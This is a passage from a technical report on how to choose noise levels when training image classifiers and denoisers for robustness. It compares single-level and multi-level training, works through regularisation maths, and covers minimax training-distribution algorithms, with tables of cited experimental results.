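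A similar problem may affect Hou and Liu's matrix. Their specialist for 8/255 reaches 31.29% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues from the previous section, plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 at the same ε reached 46.74%, with clean accuracy only about one point lower. A late checkpoint or other training settings could explain the 15-point difference. If the stronger network replaces the specialist in the attack-share calculation for AutoAttack, it becomes the best choice once about 22% of inputs are attacked, compared with 50% for the original specialist. The other specialists might also improve with better training, so the true threshold is uncertain.

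Fast adversarial training, which saves time by replacing the multi-step search with one or a few steps, can fail more abruptly. *SORA* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several fast methods, including MultiGrad. When MultiGrad networks were trained and tested at the same level, their accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack was 66.49% at 4/255, 43.33% at 8/255, 36.65% at 12/255 and 0.00% at 16/255. Another fast method reached 29.23% at 16/255, so some robustness is achievable at that level. The MultiGrad network trained at 16/255 had learned to withstand only the weak attack used in training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher than that of the 12/255 network, 74.87% against 73.50%, which is a warning sign because a stronger training attack should have lowered it. If a specialist curve included this zero at 16/255, almost any other network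 would have a negative gap there.

Finally, a test level outside the band can favour the wrong network. At 8/255, the network trained at that level leads Hou and Liu's other specialists by at least 6.5 points. But if real perturbations never exceed 2/255, that network is the worst of the four adversarially trained ones at every level that matters. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares an ordinary network with two trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and tests them at one of those two levels, which favours the network trained at it. The kind of perturbation matters in the same way. The CIFAR-10 defence that Scionis and colleagues rank first under ℓ∞ attacks, which it was trained on, is in the bottom half under each of the three other norms they tested.

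## Training at one noise level or over a range

The simplest approach is to train at a single noise level. If that level is very low, training can even raise clean accuracy. Stronger noise protects the model well near the training level but often poorly at other levels, so a model that must handle a range of noise levels usually needs to be trained on a range.

### Why a little noise can raise clean accuracy

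Take a network with one output f(x) and the squared error (f(x) − y)² as its loss. For small Gaussian noise δ, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss at x + δ from its value, slope and curvature at x. The slope term averages to zero, because the noise is as often positive as negative. The curvature term leaves σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives, which for the squared error gives

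$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(f(x+\delta)-y)^2\big]\approx (f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\Delta f(x)$$

Here ∇f is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input value, and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) notes that the last term vanishes when the network fits its training labels, since f(x) is then close to y. This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared gradient, which statisticians call Tikhonov regularisation. Christopher Bishop established its link with noise training in 1995. *Quantum machine learning* (2017) summarises his result as "neighbouring inputs are encouraged to have similar outputs".

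The shrinkage model from earlier in the report is a special case. Its estimator ax has gradient a and no curvature, so the penalty is a²σ², the second term of its risk. The formula is exact at any σ for a linear estimator, but for a neural network it holds only while the noise is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes.

With cross-entropy and two classes, the gradient penalty becomes (σ²/2) p(1 − p)‖∇z‖², where z is the score in favour of the right class and p is the probability the network assigns to that class. The penalty is largest at p = 0.5 and disappears as p approaches 1, so weak noise mainly flattens the network around images it classifies with low confidence.

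A worked example shows how this can improve predictions on clean inputs. Suppose that y equals x plus a random error with standard deviation 2, that x has variance 1, and that the model is y = ax, so the right value of a is 1. With 100 examples, ordinary least squares gives an estimate of a with a mean squared error of 0.04. Noise training divides that estimate by 1 + σ², and the mean squared error becomes

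$$\frac{\sigma^4+0.04}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

For small σ, training noise reduces random error in proportion to σ², while the error from shrinking the estimate grows only as σ⁴, so a little noise always helps here. The total error is lowest at σ = 0.2, where it is 0.0385. It returns to 0.04, its value without noise, at σ = 0.29 and rises to 0.066 at σ = 0.5.

The best σ depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 examples, the estimate is already precise, and the best σ falls to 0.02. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) describes a related result from Bishop's work, that training on corrupted inputs leads to the true minimum of the error if the corruption shrinks to zero as the number of corrupted inputs grows. So weak noise helps by compensating for limited data, and an engineer with a very large dataset should expect less gain from it.

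### Where the gain turns into a loss

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, used two datasets to look for the noise level at which clean accuracy stops rising and starts to fall. They added a random amount between −ε and ε, all equally likely, to every input value. The first dataset has 4,674 points in a plane, divided into two classes. The clean accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rose from 99.53% without noise to 99.78% at ε = 0.007. That removes more than half of the errors, but accuracy then fell to 97.35% at ε = 0.03. They averaged over 1,200 runs, so chance can't explain the rise. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training point, gained nothing from noise up to ε = 0.03. It already places its boundary midway between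 the classes, so noise had little to smooth.

On CIFAR-10 they trained a WideResNet-28-10 at eight noise levels, with 20 runs at each.

| Trained at ε | Clean | Test 0.05 | Test 0.106 | Test 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 84.1% | 59.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.02 | **91.9%** | 89.3% | 67.5% | 42.8% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | **90.8%** | 83.8% | 65.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 89.5% | **88.3%** | 77.3% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 86.7% | 88.2% | **86.1%** |
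| 0.15 | 82.0% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 85.4% |

Clean accuracy peaks at 91.93% for ε = 0.01 and is almost the same at 0.02, but at 0.03 it is lower than the ordinary network's. Siedel and colleagues stress that the 0.25-point gain over the ordinary network is not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that training noise up to 0.02 does not reduce clean accuracy and adds 8 points of accuracy at test level 0.106.

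Training at a noise level of 0.106 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.6 points. This value is half the distance between the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, so class separation alone does not require any loss of clean accuracy at that level. The turning point was about a tenth of the half-distance on CIFAR-10 and almost twice the half-distance for the points in the plane, so the distance between classes cannot be used to choose the training noise.

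The last two columns also break the usual pattern, since the best network for test level 0.15 is the one trained at 0.106. For strong random noise, Siedel and colleagues found that the best training level was at or slightly below the test level. In the exceptions in Hou and Liu's adversarial matrices, it was always slightly above the test level. An engineer should therefore try one training level on each side of the target test level.

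Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues (January 2026) found no clear gain in clean accuracy, but their mildest noise, σ = 0.1, was probably past the turning point. For comparison, uniform noise with ε = 0.02 has a standard deviation of only 0.012. When all test images were noisy, accuracy averaged over ten runs rose steeply as the share of noisy training images increased to about 10%, then levelled off.

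The pattern was the same for other kinds of damage. On images with a fifth of their pixels randomly turned black or white, a network trained without noise was about 25% accurate. When 10% to 20% of the training images were damaged, accuracy rose to about 91%. Even with much larger shares of damaged images, clean accuracy only fell from about 92% to 91%. This is what we would expect if the ordinary network fails because it saw too few damaged images in training, rather than because clean and damaged images need different rules.

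### Analog chips, whose noise drifts

An analog chip represents numbers as voltages, currents or light, which saves a great deal of energy compared with a digital chip but adds random noise to every result. Qin and Vucinic (2018), in *Noisy Computations during Inference*, measured how much training with such noise helps. They multiplied each internal result by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, so the noise grows with the signal. At σ = 1, where the noise is as strong as the signal, a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise was only 29.9% accurate, while the same design trained at σ = 1 reached 66.9%.

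For this network, the best training noise level matched the test level at every noisy setting listed. With no noise at test time, the best training level was σ = 0.1, which gave 92.8% accuracy against 92.5% for ordinary training. That network was chosen from several by its test score, so part of the 0.3-point gain may be luck.

Running the chip 20 times per image and taking a majority vote raised accuracy at σ = 1 from 66.9% to 89.1%. It also changed the best training level, which became 0.2 for a test level of 0.4, 0.3 for 0.6 and 0.8 for 1.0. The vote cancels part of the noise, so the network can be trained with less of it. The choice of training level therefore depends on the noise left after any averaging in the finished system.

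Training at the test noise level assumes that this level is constant. An analog chip's noise changes with temperature, interference and age, and can differ between chips of the same type. Wang and colleagues, whose relative-area score the previous section used, trained a small network, LeNet-5, with noise of σ = 1.0 on its activations and tested it from σ = 0.1 to 3.0, a range based on earlier measurements of analog hardware. Accuracy was highest at the training level and lower on either side. Storing the network's numbers with only four bits, or training it to tolerate small changes in its weights, also gave some protection, but less than noise training.

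### Drawing the level around a known value

Their remedy keeps the measured noise σ_train as a reference and draws a new level for every training image:

$$\sigma_{\text{var}}\sim N(\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{train}},\,\theta),\qquad \text{noise}\sim N(0,\,\sigma_{\text{var}})$$

In this notation the second argument is a standard deviation. The parameter θ sets how widely the noise levels spread, and α shifts their centre. A network trained on a spread of levels performs best somewhat above the middle of the spread, so α has to be less than 1 for the network to perform well at σ_train.

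To choose α and θ, Wang and colleagues trained networks over a grid of values and applied two rules:

1. Keep only the settings whose accuracy at σ_train is at least that of ordinary noise training at σ_train.
2. Among these, take the setting with the largest relative area under the accuracy curve.

Increasing θ kept raising the relative area, so without the first rule the search would always pick the widest spread. With that rule, they settled on α = 0.45 and found that θ = 0.4σ_train roughly fits the best spreads.

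With those values, the level exceeds σ_train when a standard bell-curve number is larger than (1 − 0.45)/0.4 = 1.375, which happens in 8.5% of draws. About eleven images in twelve therefore carry less noise than the chip, and the average level is about half of σ_train. The formula also gives a negative level in 13% of draws. If the program multiplies a standard bell-curve number by the level, the sign makes no difference. If it sets negative levels to zero, those images become clean, so anyone copying the recipe needs to know which the code does.

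The two rules selected values of θ that differ from the rough fit at some noise levels. The table gives these values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the resulting share of draws above σ_train at α = 0.45, and the relative area before and after.

| σ_train | θ | Draws above σ_train | Relative area, single level | Relative area, drawn levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 13.6% | 37.9% | 43.2% |
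| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 13.6% | 58.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 7.9% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| 1.3 | 0.65 | 13.6% | 79.3% | 97.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.75 | 8.2% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

At σ_train = 0.5, drawing the training noise levels at random gives a larger relative area than any single level in the table, with no loss of accuracy at 0.5. The gain at σ_train = 0.1 is much smaller because the test levels go up to 3.0, while the training level almost never exceeds 0.2. At σ_train = 0.3, the selected θ makes the distribution so narrow that nearly all the draws lie below σ_train. Wang and colleagues suspect that this θ was a poor choice, because accuracy at σ_train also dropped when they reused it on other datasets. The other settings mostly transferred well to a larger network and to harder images.

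In the shrinkage model, where only the mean squared noise matters, α = 0.45 and θ = 0.4σ_train would be equivalent to training at a constant 0.60σ_train. The real networks performed no worse at σ_train, which suggests that they estimate the noise level from the signal instead of applying one rule to all levels.

Two things limit how widely these numbers apply. First, the relative area covers the whole range from 0.1 to 3.0, while a chip measured at 0.5 may only drift between, say, 0.4 and 0.7, where the gain must be smaller. Second, the noise has a fixed size in these experiments, so a network can reduce its effect by making its internal signals larger. Qin and Vucinic held signal strength constant in their additive-noise tests to keep the comparison fair. Larger signals don't help a classifier of noisy photographs, because the noise enters with the picture.

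### Uniform levels and fixed sets of levels

When there is no reference level, the natural choice is to draw the level uniformly from the band. Hou and Liu did this for adversarial training of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε between 0 and 8/255. The table compares the result with the two best specialists from the earlier matrix on the same four scores.

| Trained at | Average, equal shares | Average, 80% clean | Worst level | Largest gap | Relative area |
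|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 70.6% | **84.0%** | 36.6% | **6.6** | 96.2% |
| 8/255 | 69.8% | 80.5% | **43.1%** | 11.0 | 96.9% |
| Uniform levels | **71.2%** | 83.5% | 39.2% | 7.5 | **97.9%** |

The uniform network has the best average over the five levels, but only by 0.6 points, and the 4/255 specialist's largest gap is smaller. Compared with the specialist for each level, the uniform network is 7.5 points worse on clean inputs, 3.0 worse at 1/255, 0.7 worse at 2/255, 1.5 better at 4/255 and 3.9 worse at 8/255. Its gaps are larger at the ends of the range because training at neighboring levels helps, and the end levels have neighbors on only one side.

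Training on uniformly drawn noise levels can lose more accuracy at the top of the range when that noise is very hard. In a separate experiment by Hou and Liu with levels from 0 to 0.3, the uniform network was 5.3 points more accurate on clean inputs than a network trained only at 0.3, but its accuracy at 0.3 was only 3.6%, compared with 12.2% for the other network. Few training examples had noise near 0.3, and the easier examples had more influence on training.

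For random noise, the choice between training at one level and at several depends on the kinds of image damage expected in use. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. One version used only σ = 0.5, and another drew σ from five values between 0.08 and 0.38. Both kept clean accuracy within 0.2 points of the original 76.1%. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of images damaged by noise, blur, weather and digital processing, the single-level version was more accurate on the kinds of damage other than noise, at 47.1% against 45.2%.

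The ranking reversed on Gaussian noise itself. Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each image until the network made a mistake, and recorded the median length of the noise at that point. It was 39 for the original network, 75 for the σ = 0.5 version and 130 for the version with five levels. On an image of this size, noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of roughly 135 after clipping, so the single-level version typically failed on noise much weaker than the noise it trained on. This is probably because it trained only on clean images and images at σ = 0.5. Noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the original, so neither group covers the distances in between. Training on clean images and one strong noise level can therefore leave a network weak at the levels in between, and testing only at the two training levels would not reveal this.

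The spread of training noise levels also matters. In *Beyond Pretrained Features*, You, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to remove noise from ImageNet pictures, then used it as a defence by adding random noise to the input, removing it along with any attack, and classifying the result. Networks trained at a single noise level σ restored images well only near that σ. Among networks trained on random levels, the best compromise between clean accuracy and accuracy under a PGD attack came from drawing σ from a bell-like distribution with a mean of 75 on the 0–255 scale and a standard deviation of 15. Distributions with the same mean but a standard deviation of 43, or spread uniformly from 0 to 250, did less well.

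The spread also let the user set the compromise after training. With noise of 70 at test time, the defence had 78.7% clean accuracy and 34.6% under the PGD attack. With 140 it had 70.7% and 39.8%. A network trained at one level offers only one useful setting, because any other lowers both numbers. (Attacks on a defence that adds its own random noise are hard to run at full strength, so the figures under attack may be somewhat too high.)

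### Extra weight on clean inputs

In Hou and Liu's experiment, a uniform distribution over noise levels leaves the largest gap at level zero. The obvious correction is to train on clean images more often, which they tested by giving the clean level a probability of M/(M + 4) and splitting the rest equally among 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Setting M = 1 gives the uniform distribution.

| Share of clean images | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, 8/255 | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, 8/255 |
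|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (M = 1) | 92.08% | 43.45% | 94.19% | **48.27%** |
| 33% (M = 2) | 92.77% | 44.85% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| 43% (M = 3) | **93.85%** | **45.16%** | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 50% (M = 4) | 93.62% | 44.23% | **94.91%** | 43.71% |

For the smaller network, increasing the share of clean images from 20% to 43% raised both clean accuracy and accuracy at 8/255. For the larger one, increasing it from 20% to 50% raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points and lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 4.56. By the threshold formula in the previous section, this improves overall accuracy only if fewer than 13.6% of inputs are attacked at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the smaller network gained 4.2 points of clean accuracy from the same change and lost nothing at 8/255.

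These figures come from a conditional network, which receives ε as an input and can therefore apply a different rule to clean images. A network without that input has to use one rule for all noise levels, so it should lose more robustness when clean images get extra weight. Its clean accuracy is already lower before that change, at 87.59% for the uniform network in the previous table compared with 92.08% for the conditional network with equal shares.

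For an ordinary network, the better guide is the half-clean experiment of Tsipras and colleagues described earlier, where clean accuracy rose by 5.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 4.4. That trade raises overall accuracy if fewer than 54% of inputs are attacked. Including some clean examples in training is thus often worthwhile, but it is likely to reduce accuracy at the highest noise levels in the range.

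### When training on several levels beats the specialist

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found a case where training on a range of noise levels beat the specialists, the standard so far, at every level. They used diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise from random static, as one-step denoisers. The model cleans the noisy image once, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. To learn why these models work so well, they trained seven on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their training noise. The table shows the accuracy of the same classifier on the images each model cleaned.

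| Denoiser trained at | Test σ = 0.25 | Test σ = 0.5 | Test σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| All levels from 0 to 0.25 | 84.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| All levels from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | **46.0%** |
| The full range of a standard diffusion model | **85.5%** | **72.3%** | 44.8% |

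Each denoiser trained on a single noise level is close to useless at other levels, even lower ones. The denoiser trained on three levels beats all three of these at their own levels, by 2.6, 8.0 and 7.5 points, although only some of its training images have any given level. Training on levels drawn from the whole interval up to 1.0 adds another 2.4 to 3.5 points. Extending the range far beyond 1.0 gains a little more at the two lower levels but loses 1.2 points at the highest.

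The earlier argument that a specialist can't lose at its own level assumes perfect training on unlimited data. With limited data, a specialist also makes errors of estimation, and examples at other levels can reduce them. Suppose that two noise levels call for parameter values a₁ and a₂, and that n examples at one level give an estimate with variance v/n. The specialist's mean squared error is v/n. A model that uses the average of the two estimates at both levels has an error of

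$$\frac{(a_1-a_2)^2}{4}+\frac{v}{2n}$$

The first term is the cost of compromise, and the second is half the specialist's error. Sharing is better whenever (a₁ − a₂)² is less than 2v/n. With a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.8 and v = 4, the limit is 200 examples. At n = 100, sharing lowers the error from 0.04 to 0.03, and at n = 1,000 it raises it from 0.004 to 0.012. (Noisy copies of the same photographs are not independent examples, so the real benefit is smaller than this formula gives.)

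A diffusion model's denoiser avoids most of the compromise because it receives the noise level as an input. It can reuse what is common to all levels, such as the shapes of edges and objects, and adjust the rest. Training on weakly noisy images probably also teaches it details that are hard to learn at σ = 1.0, where little of the picture is visible. The specialists' performance may have collapsed at other noise levels partly because they were given input values that were absent from their training.

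Carlini and colleagues give good evidence that the gain from shared learning can outweigh the loss from compromise in a network that is given the noise level. The evidence is weaker for networks that aren't given the level, but it supports the same conclusion over part of the band. Hou and Liu's uniform network beat the network trained only at 4/255 by 1.5 points, and Wang and colleagues' networks trained with randomly drawn levels were up to 1.0 point better at σ_train than those trained only at that level. The loss from compromise is more likely to outweigh the gain from shared learning at the ends of a band and where data are plentiful.

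### A procedure for choosing by hand

1. Write down the band, the test distribution p if anyone knows it, and the score that will decide. If p is known and only the average loss matters, train on p.
2. Train an ordinary network and single-level networks at the middle and top of the band. If one of them scores well enough, stop there.
3. If the noise has a known typical value and drifts around it, draw the level from the bell curve with α = 0.45 and θ = 0.4σ_train, and compare its accuracy at σ_train with that of the single-level network.
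4. Otherwise draw the level uniformly over the band, with some clean images in every batch.
5. Test on validation images at the training levels and halfway between them.
6. If the gap is largest at level zero, raise the clean share in steps to about half, and stop when the loss at the top outweighs the gain. If the gap is largest at the top, put more weight there.
7. Repeat the two or three best settings with different random starting weights, since many of the differences above are smaller than a point, and use the test images only for the winner.

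If the gaps stay uneven after a few rounds, it is more efficient to compute the weights than to go on adjusting them, which is the subject of the next section. Most mistakes show in the accuracy curve before that point:

| Sign | Likely mistake | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy is well below the ordinary network's, and the top of the band gains little | Training noise too strong | Lower the highest training level |
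| Accuracy peaks at one level and falls on both sides | One training level for a whole band | Draw the level from a range |
| Accuracy is good at zero and at the training level but poor between them | Clean images mixed with a single strong level | Add the levels in between |
| Clean accuracy matches the ordinary network's, but accuracy drops steeply near the top | Too much clean weight, or too few strong examples | Move weight to the top levels |
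| Accuracy falls across the band when the range is widened | Training levels beyond those in use | Cut the range back to the band |
| The network trails the specialists at every level, on training images too | Network too small or training too short | Enlarge it or train longer before changing the levels |
| The network beats the specialists by several points at every level | Shared learning, or badly trained specialists | Retrain the specialists before trusting the gaps |

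## Computing a training distribution that balances all levels

Gnansambandam and Chan devised an algorithm for denoisers that can replace the trial and error of raising one level's weight by hand and retraining. It compares one network with the specialists at each noise level and shifts training samples towards the levels where the network falls furthest behind.

### Limiting the gap or minimising it

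Training on the test distribution p is best when only the average loss in use matters, because it minimises exactly that average. The best π changes if no level may fall too far behind. Let r(σ) be the specialist's loss at level σ, so that the gap of f is R(f | σ) − r(σ). Gnansambandam and Chan state two problems. The limited-gap problem minimises the average loss while keeping every gap at or below a tolerance c:

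$$\min_f \int R(f\,|\,\sigma)\,p(\sigma)\,d\sigma\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(f\,|\,\sigma)-r(\sigma)\le c\ \text{ for every }\sigma$$

The minimax problem ignores p and makes the largest gap as small as possible:

$$\min_f\;\max_\sigma\;\big\{R(f\,|\,\sigma)-r(\sigma)\big\}$$

The limited-gap problem has no solution if c is smaller than any network can achieve. Solving the minimax problem gives the smallest achievable c, so Gnansambandam and Chan suggest doing that first and then choosing a somewhat larger value.

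### How a limit becomes a training distribution

The standard way to handle a limit is to charge for breaking it. Give each level a price λ(σ) ≥ 0, and add to the average loss the price times the amount by which the gap exceeds c:

$$\int R(f|\sigma)\,p(\sigma)\,d\sigma+\int\lambda(\sigma)\big\{R(f|\sigma)-r(\sigma)-c\big\}d\sigma$$

$$=\int R(f|\sigma)\,\big\{p(\sigma)+\lambda(\sigma)\big\}\,d\sigma\;-\int\lambda(\sigma)\big\{r(\sigma)+c\big\}\,d\sigma$$

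The last integral does not depend on f, so for fixed λ(σ), the best network is the one that ordinary training finds when it draws noise levels in proportion to p(σ) + λ(σ). Dividing this sum by its integral over σ turns it into a probability distribution without changing the best network.

The multipliers λ come from the dual problem. Let g(λ) be the smallest value of the expression over all networks. For a network that respects the limit, the penalty term is zero or negative, so g(λ) is never above the lowest average loss that the limit allows. The dual problem is to choose λ to make this lower bound as high as possible. The slope of g in each level's multiplier is the current network's gap at that level minus c, so the multiplier should rise where the gap is above c and fall where it is below. Since g is a minimum of functions that are linear in λ, it is concave, and climbing in small steps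 leads to its highest point.

At the solution, a level's Lagrange multiplier is above zero only if its gap equals c. The other levels are sampled in the same proportions relative to one another as under p.

In the minimax problem, the largest gap t is also a variable. The Lagrangian becomes t(1 − ∫λ) + ∫λ(σ){R(f | σ) − r(σ)}dσ, which has a minimum over t only if the multipliers λ(σ) integrate to one. λ is then the training distribution, and p no longer appears.

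For the limited-gap problem, the algorithm is:

1. Divide the band into bins, train a specialist for each, and record its loss r.
2. Set every λ to zero, so that π = p.
3. Train the network for some epochs (passes through the training images), drawing noise levels from π.
4. Measure the gap at each level on validation images.
5. Replace each λ(σ) by λ(σ) + α(gap − c), where α is a small step size, and set any negative result to zero.
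6. Make π proportional to p + λ and return to step 3, until the gaps respect the limit and the weights settle.

If one weight keeps growing round after round, c is probably smaller than the network can achieve.

### The calculation for the shrinkage estimator

The shrinkage estimator with multiplier a has a gap of (σ_y² + σ²)(a − a_σ)² at level σ, where a_σ is the specialist's multiplier. Take σ_y = 10 and a band from 0 to 10. With u = 100 + σ², which runs from 100 to 200, the gap becomes

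$$\text{gap}=\frac{(ua-100)^2}{u}=a^2u-200a+\frac{10{,}000}{u}$$

This function of u is a straight line plus a curve that bends upwards, so it has no peak inside the band. The largest gap is therefore always at σ = 0 or σ = 10, and the minimax problem involves only those two noise levels.

Training on equal shares of clean samples and samples at σ = 10 gives a = 0.667, with gaps of 11.1 at σ = 0 and 5.6 at σ = 10. The gap is larger on clean samples, so their share should rise. The table shows the result of raising it in each round by half a percentage point per unit of difference between the two gaps.

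| Round | Clean share | a | Gap at σ = 0 | Gap at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.667 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 52.8% | 0.679 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 54.7% | 0.688 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 56.9% | 0.699 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 58.4% | 0.706 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Limit | 58.6% | 0.707 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The exact solution is a = 1/√2. This minimax solution equalises the gaps only at levels that receive weight. The gap is still zero at σ = 6.4, although Gnansambandam and Chan describe the minimax solution in general as making the gap the same at every level.

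For the minimax problem, Gnansambandam and Chan add a multiple of each gap to its weight and then divide all the weights by their total. Taken literally, this rule stops changing the weights when the gaps are proportional to the weights, whatever the step size. In the example, it would stop at a clean share of 55.8%, with unequal gaps of 9.4 and 7.5. Replacing the division with a subtraction avoids this problem. The same amount is subtracted from every weight and negative weights are set to zero, with the amount chosen so that the resulting weights add up to one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use this rule for a related problem in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*.

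If p is uniform over the band, the limited-gap problem gives a result between the other two.

| Aim | a | Gap at σ = 0 | Gap at σ = 10 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | 0.750 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 25.00 |
| Lowest average risk with no gap above 9 | 0.712 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 25.19 |
| Smallest largest gap | 0.707 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 25.25 |

For the limit of 9, the Lagrange multiplier is 0.119 at σ = 10 and zero elsewhere. The training distribution is therefore 89.4% uniform samples and 10.6% extra samples at σ = 10. The multiplier is also the rate at which the average risk falls, per unit, when the limit is loosened slightly. Here, cutting the largest gap by nearly a third raises the average risk by only 1%.

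### What neural networks lose

The algorithm is guaranteed to find the right answer if the loss is convex, the set of available estimators is convex, and c leaves some room. A set of estimators is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The set of shrinkage estimators is convex because a weighted average of two multipliers is another multiplier. The set of networks of a fixed size generally isn't, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of that size can compute.

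Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two noise levels and training can produce only three networks. Network A has gaps of 0 and 10, network B has gaps of 10 and 0, and network C has gaps of 6 and 6. C has the smallest worst-case gap. But if a share w of the samples comes from the first level, the average gap is 10(1 − w) for A, 10w for B and 6 for C. Either A or B always has an average of 5 or less, so no training distribution selects C. The algorithm moves towards w = 50%, where the slightest change in w switches training between A and B.

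If the designer can average the outputs of A and B and the loss is convex, the averaged predictions have gaps of at most 5 at both levels, which is better than C. A larger network might be able to reproduce that average.

In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) trained a network under several limits on how much its predictions could depend on protected attributes such as race and gender, with penalty weights that rose whenever the network broke a limit. After accuracy settled, the network broke at least one limit in 85% of training iterations, and it kept alternating between meeting and breaking most of them. Stopping at an arbitrary moment would therefore probably give a network that breaks a limit.

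They also prove that, under some assumptions on the losses, the final network's constraint values approach those of the ideal solution as the network class gets richer. The error bound shrinks with √ν, where ν measures how far the class is from being able to represent any function in the convex set. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) shows that the dual problem has the same optimal value as the original problem, even for non-convex losses, if the model can be any function. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) gives a similar bound on the gap between the two values for neural networks when the constraints apply to individual samples.

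These results don't establish how large a particular network must be. An engineer can guard against the switching by saving a checkpoint each round and keeping the one whose largest gap on validation images is smallest.

### The denoiser experiment

Gnansambandam and Chan tested the method on DnCNN, a 20-layer denoising network, with noise from σ = 0 to 100 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They split this range into ten bins, trained a specialist network for each, and ran 25 rounds of ten epochs each.

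The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB), that each network lost relative to the specialists, with the share of training samples in brackets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so higher is better. A loss of 1 dB means 26% more squared error, and a loss of 10 dB means ten times as much.

| Noise level | Specialist's PSNR | Loss, uniform sampling | Loss, limit of 0.4 dB | Loss, minimax |
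|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 38.04 | 0.80 (10%) | 0.40 (32.7%) | 0.18 (81.3%) |
| 10–20 | 31.73 | 0.32 (10%) | 0.27 (12.0%) | 0.19 (7.6%) |
| 20–30 | 29.23 | 0.19 (10%) | 0.20 (9.4%) | 0.17 (3.4%) |
| 40–50 | 26.66 | 0.08 (10%) | 0.10 (6.8%) | 0.13 (1.3%) |
| 90–100 | 23.84 | 0.00 (10%) | 0.04 (6.1%) | 0.14 (0.8%) |

Uniform sampling loses 0.80 dB at the lowest noise level, or 20% more squared error, and nothing at the highest. The minimax solution puts 81.3% of the samples in the lowest bin, which reduces the loss there to 0.18 dB but adds 0.14 dB in the highest. Limiting the loss to 0.4 dB puts less than a third of the samples in the lowest bin. This halves the largest loss and adds at most 0.04 dB in any noisier bin.

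Uniform sampling gives weak noise too little weight in training because the squared errors there are small. The specialist's error in the highest bin is 26 times its error in the lowest, so a 1% improvement in the highest bin lowers the training loss more than a 20% improvement in the lowest. The model also needs fewer samples to learn high noise levels.

Much of the shift comes from the decibel scale. An equal loss in decibels means an equal ratio to the specialist's error, so the algorithm divides each bin's Lagrange multiplier by that error to get its training weight. With equal multipliers, the lowest bin therefore gets 26 times as many samples as the highest. Without this division, the lowest bin would have about 30% of the weight in the minimax solution instead of 81.3%.

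When the PSNR figures are converted back to squared errors, uniform sampling is more balanced than the minimax solution. Its largest excess over a specialist is 0.000053, compared with 0.000135 for the minimax solution, whose average squared error is also 1.7% higher. The minimax solution is more balanced only if ratios of squared errors matter more than differences, as they often do when people judge image quality. In classification, an engineer has to make a similar choice between gaps in loss and gaps in accuracy.

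Gnansambandam and Chan also offer an "80-20" rule of thumb, which gives most training samples to weak noise and a few to strong noise. They split σ from 0 to 50 into five bins and gave them 70%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2% of the samples, from weakest to strongest. Three denoising networks trained this way performed close to their specialists, with a fairly even gap that fluctuated somewhat across noise levels. The rule can be used without training specialists, but it assumes that p is uniform and that the aim is an equal gap in decibels. The experiment gives no reason to use the same percentages for a classifier.

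### The cost and the specialists

Training the specialists takes the most computing. Ten bins mean ten extra training runs, and a band with several kinds of noise needs far more. *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal* applies the method to mixtures of three kinds of noise found in laser imaging. Ten strengths of each would take 1,000 specialists, so the paper trains 18 and fits a quadratic formula to their PSNR, which varies smoothly with the noise strengths. The whole procedure took 139 hours on a graphics processor, compared with a predicted 7,000 hours or more for the full grid and 7.5 for uniform sampling.

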